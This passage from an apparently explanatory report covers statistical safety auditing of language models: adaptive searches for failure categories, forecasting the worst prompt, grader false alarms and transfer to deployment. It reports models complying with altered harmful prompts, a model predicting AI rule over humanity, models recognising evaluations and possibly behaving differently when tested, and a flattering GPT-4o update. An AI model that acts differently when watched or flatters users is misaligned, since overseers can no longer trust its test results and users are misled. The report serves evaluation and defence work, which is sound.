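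| GPT-4.1-Mini, no support for AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no support for illegal behaviour | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, no support for illegal behaviour | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Both searches beat random choice in every setting tested. The second method found high-scoring categories with fewer queries, though its final scores were usually slightly lower. Some results were surprising. When users asked Llama-3.1-8B for long-range predictions about technology, for example, it often replied that AI would rule over humanity.

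These scores are not failure rates, but the auditor can estimate a category's failure rate by drawing new queries from it and counting the harmful replies. The 16 queries used in the search are not enough, because the search selects categories that did badly partly by chance. With 102,400 queries, a random search can score 6,400 categories. If the model failed 5% of the time in every category, about 45 would still have four or more failures out of 16.

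To estimate harm after release, the auditor also needs to know how often users send such queries. If one in 100,000 of a billion daily queries falls in a category, and the model fails on 30% of those, it will fail about 3,000 times a day. Public chat records may give a poor estimate of the category's share of queries, and a targeted search can't supply it. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) say in *CART* that the results of their own adaptive search do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

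If a targeted search finds no bad category, the auditor can't put an upper limit on the failure rate without having measured the search's detection rate. Searching random categories is a worse way to find failures, but it does give an upper limit. If all 102,400 replies in a random search were harmless, the auditor could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.003%, provided that queries in the same category were no more alike than any others. If all 16 queries in a category always gave the same result, there would be only 6,400 independent results, and the limit would be 0.05%. Both limits apply to queries from the two trained models, not to queries from real users.

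### Forecasting the worst prompt

A clean test of 1,000 prompts doesn't show what will happen with 100,000. Jones and colleagues try to forecast this from the probability that each tested prompt produces a harmful reply, even when that probability is tiny. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of S(ψ) is close to a straight line at high scores:

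ln S(ψ) ≈ Aψ + B

Jones and colleagues fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the worst should have a score that only about one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + B) / A

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line passes through a probability of one in a million for the top 1% of prompts and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Along the straight line, it falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

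| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Forecast probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A slightly different line changes the forecast considerably. With a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5, the last figure would be 0.9%, and with 1.6 it would be 2.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

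The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time. A low forecast is more dangerous than a high one because it makes a model look safer than it is.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate without generating any replies. An outside auditor usually has to generate replies and count the harmful ones. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would get harmful replies more than half the time.

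Such a forecast is not a certificate because it comes with no stated chance of error. It also assumes that the worst prompts follow the same pattern as the ten used to fit the line. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a template that always produces a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss it 98% of the time, and the other prompts' scores might not reveal it.

The certificate by Li, Hays and colleagues, described earlier, needs only independent draws from the distribution the system will face, so it doesn't depend on the straight line. But without an assumption about the worst prompts, the auditor can claim much less. As with a fixed suite, if 1,000 random runs produce no harmful replies, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that at most about 300 of 100,000 replies would be harmful. The auditor can report both the forecast and the certificate, as long as they don't apply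 the certificate's 95% confidence to the forecast.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 prompts and the model fails on ten of them, a rate of 0.1%. If the grader catches all ten but also flags 0.5% of the harmless replies, it adds about 50 false failures. The measured failure rate is then about 0.6%, six times the true rate, and about five out of six flagged replies are harmless.

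Subtracting the expected 50 false alarms gives an unreliable estimate of the real failures, because the number of flagged replies varies by about eight from one test to the next and there are only ten real failures. The auditor would also need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the false alarms alone would account for all 60 flagged replies.

False alarms can also make a perfect model fail a test that allows no failures. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a perfect model gets through 299 runs without a flag only 22% of the time. People can fix this by checking every flagged reply, which here means reading about 60 replies instead of 10,000.

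Moshood and colleagues made 1,836 altered versions of 97 harmful prompts and ran them on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for a total of 3,672 runs. Automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but seemed to comply with the altered one. Human reviewers confirmed a case only if the altered prompt kept its harmful intent and the reply really complied. They confirmed 19 of the 312, or 6.1%. The confirmed cases make up 0.5% of all runs, while the automatic graders would have put the failure rate at 8.5%.

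Checking only the flagged replies doesn't reveal failures that the grader missed. If a grader catches 80% of failures, 299 clean runs support a limit of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%, and the auditor needs 373 clean runs to support 1%. To estimate how many failures the grader misses, people also have to read a random sample of the replies it passed. In the example with 10,000 prompts, the grader passes about 9,940. If people read 299 of them and find no failures, the grader could still have missed up to about 99, ten times the number of real failures it found.

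Adaptive searches are especially vulnerable to a bad grader, because a search for high scores will find both the categories where the model misbehaves and those where the grader wrongly reports misbehavior. Checking the grader with a second model helps most with simple verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that graders largely agreed on pass or fail but agreed less on how serious a failure was.

### From the suite to the deployed model

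An auditor who wants to apply a suite result to a released model has to assume, among other things, that the model behaves the same in a test as it does in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline.

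A certificate can be invalid for ordinary use if the model recognises test prompts and behaves differently on them, though recognition doesn't always change behaviour. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in ordinary use, recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.1%, and its chance of completing 299 runs without a failure is 74%, instead of the 5% it would be at the ordinary failure rate. Drawing the prompts at random doesn't help if the whole suite looks like a test. The result still holds for the suite under test conditions, but it no longer gives an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

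The auditor also has to assume that users' prompts resemble the suite, which may not hold. In Moshood and colleagues' tests, both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts, yet the altered versions produced 19 confirmed failures. If 5% of users' prompts are of a kind that isn't in the suite, the model could fail on all of them, so a 1% limit on the suite's failure rate allows a failure rate of up to 5.95% in use.

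A weaker assumption can still give a useful limit. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, a limit of 0.1% in the test becomes 1% in use. This assumption is hard to defend when people are trying to cause harm, because they can look for prompts that work and send them repeatedly. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such shifts in how often prompts are used.

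A certificate also covers only the version of the model that the auditor tested. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said its standard pre-release tests had looked good but had not specifically measured flattery. An auditor who had certified the previous version for flattery would have had to repeat the tests on the update.

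Updates can make a small test set outdated as well. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses past results to choose a fixed set of questions, then reuses it as an AI agent changes. This works only while the old results still show which questions are representative. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studied a similar problem by predicting the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from earlier models and one to ten of each new model's own scores. A few results from the new model improved the predictions more than data from additional old models did.
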